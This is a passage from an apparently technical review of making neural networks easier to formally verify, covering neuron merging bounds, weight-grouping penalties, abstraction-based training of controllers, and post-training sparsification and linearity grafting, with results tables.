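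One can also subtract one convex network from another, as in *CDiNN* (2021). The function (|x + 1| + |x − 1|)/2 − |x| has the same values of 0, 1 and 0 as the example above. If the two networks share no neurons, every neuron in the first is increasing and every neuron in the second is decreasing, so again no neuron needs to be copied.

### Pulling weights into groups

Sign constraints solve only the copying problem. Training could also make neurons similar by dividing each layer into groups and penalizing weight differences within each group. The merge rule gives a simple guarantee for one layer trained this way.

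Suppose that within each group, all neurons have the same label, and corresponding incoming weights and constants differ by at most δ. Let S be the largest total that the previous layer's values can reach in the input region. Merging changes each weight and constant by at most δ, so it changes the sum entering a neuron by at most δ × (S + 1). ReLU cannot enlarge this change. If the layer feeds the output directly and its outgoing weights have absolute values that add up to A, then

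increase in output ≤ A × δ × (S + 1).

For example, let S be 50 and A be 10. If the original network satisfies a property with a margin of 0.5, merging preserves the proof when δ is at most 0.5 / (10 × 51), or just under 0.001. If weights are typically 0.1, corresponding weights would have to agree to within 1%. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the groups, so 1,000 neurons in 20 groups could become 20 neurons. For an earlier layer, A would have to include the amplification by all later layers.

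The formula also suggests how to design the penalty. It should target the largest difference between neurons, because the guarantee depends on that one, and a penalty on squared differences only keeps most of them small. It should also limit A, because the near-duplicates that Martinelli and colleagues found have large outgoing weights, which magnify small differences. It should compare neurons after rescaling, so that it doesn't penalize scaled copies, which can already merge without error. Anyone can then measure δ from the trained weights, without sample inputs.

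None of the studies discussed here trained a network with such a penalty and then verified it. The closest evidence is the slow grouping that Xu, Lin and colleagues observed under ordinary weight decay. An explicit penalty might form groups sooner, but it might also reduce accuracy by grouping neurons that must stay distinct for the task.

Exact weight sharing is the limiting case, where δ is zero. Merging then adds no error, but the layer can compute only what a layer with one neuron per group could.

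### Training on abstract inputs

Some researchers have built abstraction into training by simplifying the inputs instead of the neurons. Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, trained controllers for small physical systems, such as a car that has to climb out of a valley. Their method works like this:

1. Divide the possible states, such as combinations of position and speed, into boxes.
2. Train the network on the lower and upper limits of the box that contains the current state, so that it gives the same action everywhere in the box.
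3. Evaluate the network once per box, and use the system's equations of motion to calculate which boxes can follow which.
4. Check the required properties on this finite map. If one fails, split the boxes where it failed and train again.

The verifier never has to analyze the network's neurons, so the network's size hardly affects verification time. For one property of the car, increasing the network from 2×16 to 2×200 raised the time from 26.8 to 29.1 seconds. For conventionally trained networks of the same sizes, the time with the verifier Verisig 2.0 rose from 45.5 to 3,709 seconds.

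Jin and colleagues verified all 16 combinations of network and property, compared with 8 for conventional training. These totals overstate the difference, because Verisig did not support the property in six of the eight failed cases. In the other two, simulations showed that the conventionally trained controllers violated the property. Training on boxes did little harm to performance. The average reward was higher than with conventional training in four of ten comparisons, equal in four and lower in two. According to *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a rival framework, Trainify should be faster to verify but needs more training steps on most tasks.

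In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) add a fixed layer before the network's first hidden layer. It replaces each input with the endpoints of the interval that contains it. For example, 0.35 becomes 0.3 and 0.4. Standard training algorithms work unchanged and take only a few seconds longer.

Their tool, BBReach, verified all 28 test cases. On conventionally trained networks of the same sizes, the verifier Polar verified 24 cases and Verisig verified 11 of the 14 it could handle. On an adaptive cruise control task, BBReach took about 15 seconds for both a 3×20 and a 4×100 tanh network, while Polar's time rose from 84 to 677 seconds. Polar was faster on some small networks, where Tian and colleagues had used finer boxes.

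This approach suits systems with few inputs. Tian and colleagues tested it on tasks with two to six dimensions. With ten intervals per dimension, six inputs give a million boxes, and an MNIST image would give 10⁷⁸⁴. A verifier needs only the boxes that the system can reach, but for images even that number could be enormous. The method's success also doesn't depend on the network's neurons, so it isn't evidence about whether they can be merged.

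### Changing a network after training

Other methods change a trained network to make verification easier. *VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2023) makes the weights sparse by solving a linear program for each layer in turn, minimizing the sum of the absolute weights. The constraints require every image in a validation set to keep its label and each neuron to stay in the same on/off state on each of these images.

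In the strictest setting, neurons in the layer must also keep exactly the same values on the validation images. This still leaves the weights a lot of freedom, because a first-layer neuron in an MNIST network has 784 input weights and the 200 validation images impose only 200 conditions on it. The table gives the share of 200 test images that the verifier ERAN could prove robust before and after the change.

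| Network | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×50 | 90.5% → 92.5% | 68.5% → 85.5% | 22.5% → 75.5% |
| 5×100 | 75.5% → 92% | 13.5% → 74.5% | 0.5% → 38% |
| 8×200 | 22.5% → 80% | 0.5% → 22% | 0% → 3% |

Baninajjar and colleagues report up to 76 times as many verified images, which matches the rise from 0.5% to 38%. Accuracy stayed in the same range in the strictest setting but fell to about 80% on a 9×200 network when neuron values could change by 30%.

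The modification made the network more robust, so a property proved for the modified network may not hold for the original. The modified network is therefore not an abstraction of the original. When Baninajjar and colleagues checked the 2×50 network with Marabou, the original had a real counterexample in 269 of 1,800 queries for which the modified network was provably robust.

Sparse weights might also help merging, although Baninajjar and colleagues did not test this. Zero weights match one another exactly, and they reduce the need for sign splitting. If each neuron kept only three outgoing weights with random signs, all three would share a sign in a quarter of the neurons, whereas almost no neurons with 50 outgoing weights would have a single sign.

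In *Linearity Grafting* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues remove nonlinearity instead of weights. They start with an adversarially trained network and look for neurons that are unstable on many images but have little influence on the output. They replace the ReLU in each of these neurons with a linear function, a × z + b, and then retrain the network along with a and b. The table gives their results with half the ReLUs replaced. The radius was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

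| Network | Accuracy | Unstable neurons | Images verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seven layers | 99.3% → 98.7% | 31.3% → 5.9% | 0.1% → 82.3% |
| SVHN, seven layers | 89.7% → 78.8% | 10.8% → 3.1% | 16.7% → 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10, four layers | 80.0% → 74.1% | 15.9% → 5.4% | 37.4% → 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 84.9% → 62.2% | 17.8% → 4.3% | 1.3% → 39.1% |

Accuracy fell slightly on MNIST but substantially on the other datasets. On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the chosen ReLUs with zero. This raised the share verified to 48.4%, so most of the gain came from removing the nonlinearity rather than from the learned linear functions.

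Linear neurons can be merged exactly for every input, unlike ReLUs that are stable only in one region. As with the always-on neurons in REDNet, merging them may not make the network smaller if the next layer is wide, but the network still has fewer ReLUs to analyze.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues object that the original network limits what any change after training can achieve, and that the optimization behind the sparse networks may not scale. Baninajjar and colleagues needed 40 seconds to modify the 2×50 network and 618 seconds for the 8×200 one. Consistency training verified more images than grafting did on what appears to be the same seven-layer MNIST architecture, at the same radius, which supports the first objection, although the starting networks and time limits differed.

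### Why not train a small network?

If training produces a wide network whose neurons can be merged with almost no error, the merged network is nearly as accurate as the original. This raises the question of why anyone should train the wide network at all.

The results for sparse networks support this objection. At all three radii in the table, ERAN verified more MNIST images on the unmodified 2×50 network than on the modified 8×200 one, so starting with a small network was more effective than modifying a large one. But having few weights does not by itself make a network easier to verify. Baninajjar and colleagues also tested 7×200 networks from which other researchers had deleted 10 to 90% of the weights, starting with the smallest, and found them no easier to verify than the original.

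One reply is that wide networks train better. Doimo and colleagues found that neurons beyond the critical width still reduced test error by averaging out noise. Jin and colleagues' larger controllers also earned slightly higher rewards, such as −110 instead of −112 on the car task. But Mao, Müller and colleagues found that the gains from width can be small in certified training.

A developer also doesn't have to keep a wide network to benefit from its better training. Ashok and colleagues suggest training the wide network, merging its neurons, and deploying the merged version. Even this is justified only if the merged network outperforms one of the same size trained from scratch, and they did not make that comparison.

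A stronger reply is that the merges a query allows depend on its margin. A wide network with loosely similar neurons could serve both easy and hard queries, whereas a permanently merged one would lose the detail needed for the hard ones.

The neurons that can merge also depend on the input region. On MNIST, Ladner and Althoff's reductions for small regions around single images removed far more neurons than those of Serra and colleagues, which had to be exact for all valid inputs. If each of ten regions needs a different tenth of the neurons, every region allows a 90% reduction, but no neuron is unnecessary everywhere. Training a small network therefore cannot replace this kind of abstraction. It could replace abstraction when penalties make neurons nearly identical for all inputs, because the resulting wide network does little more than a small one could.
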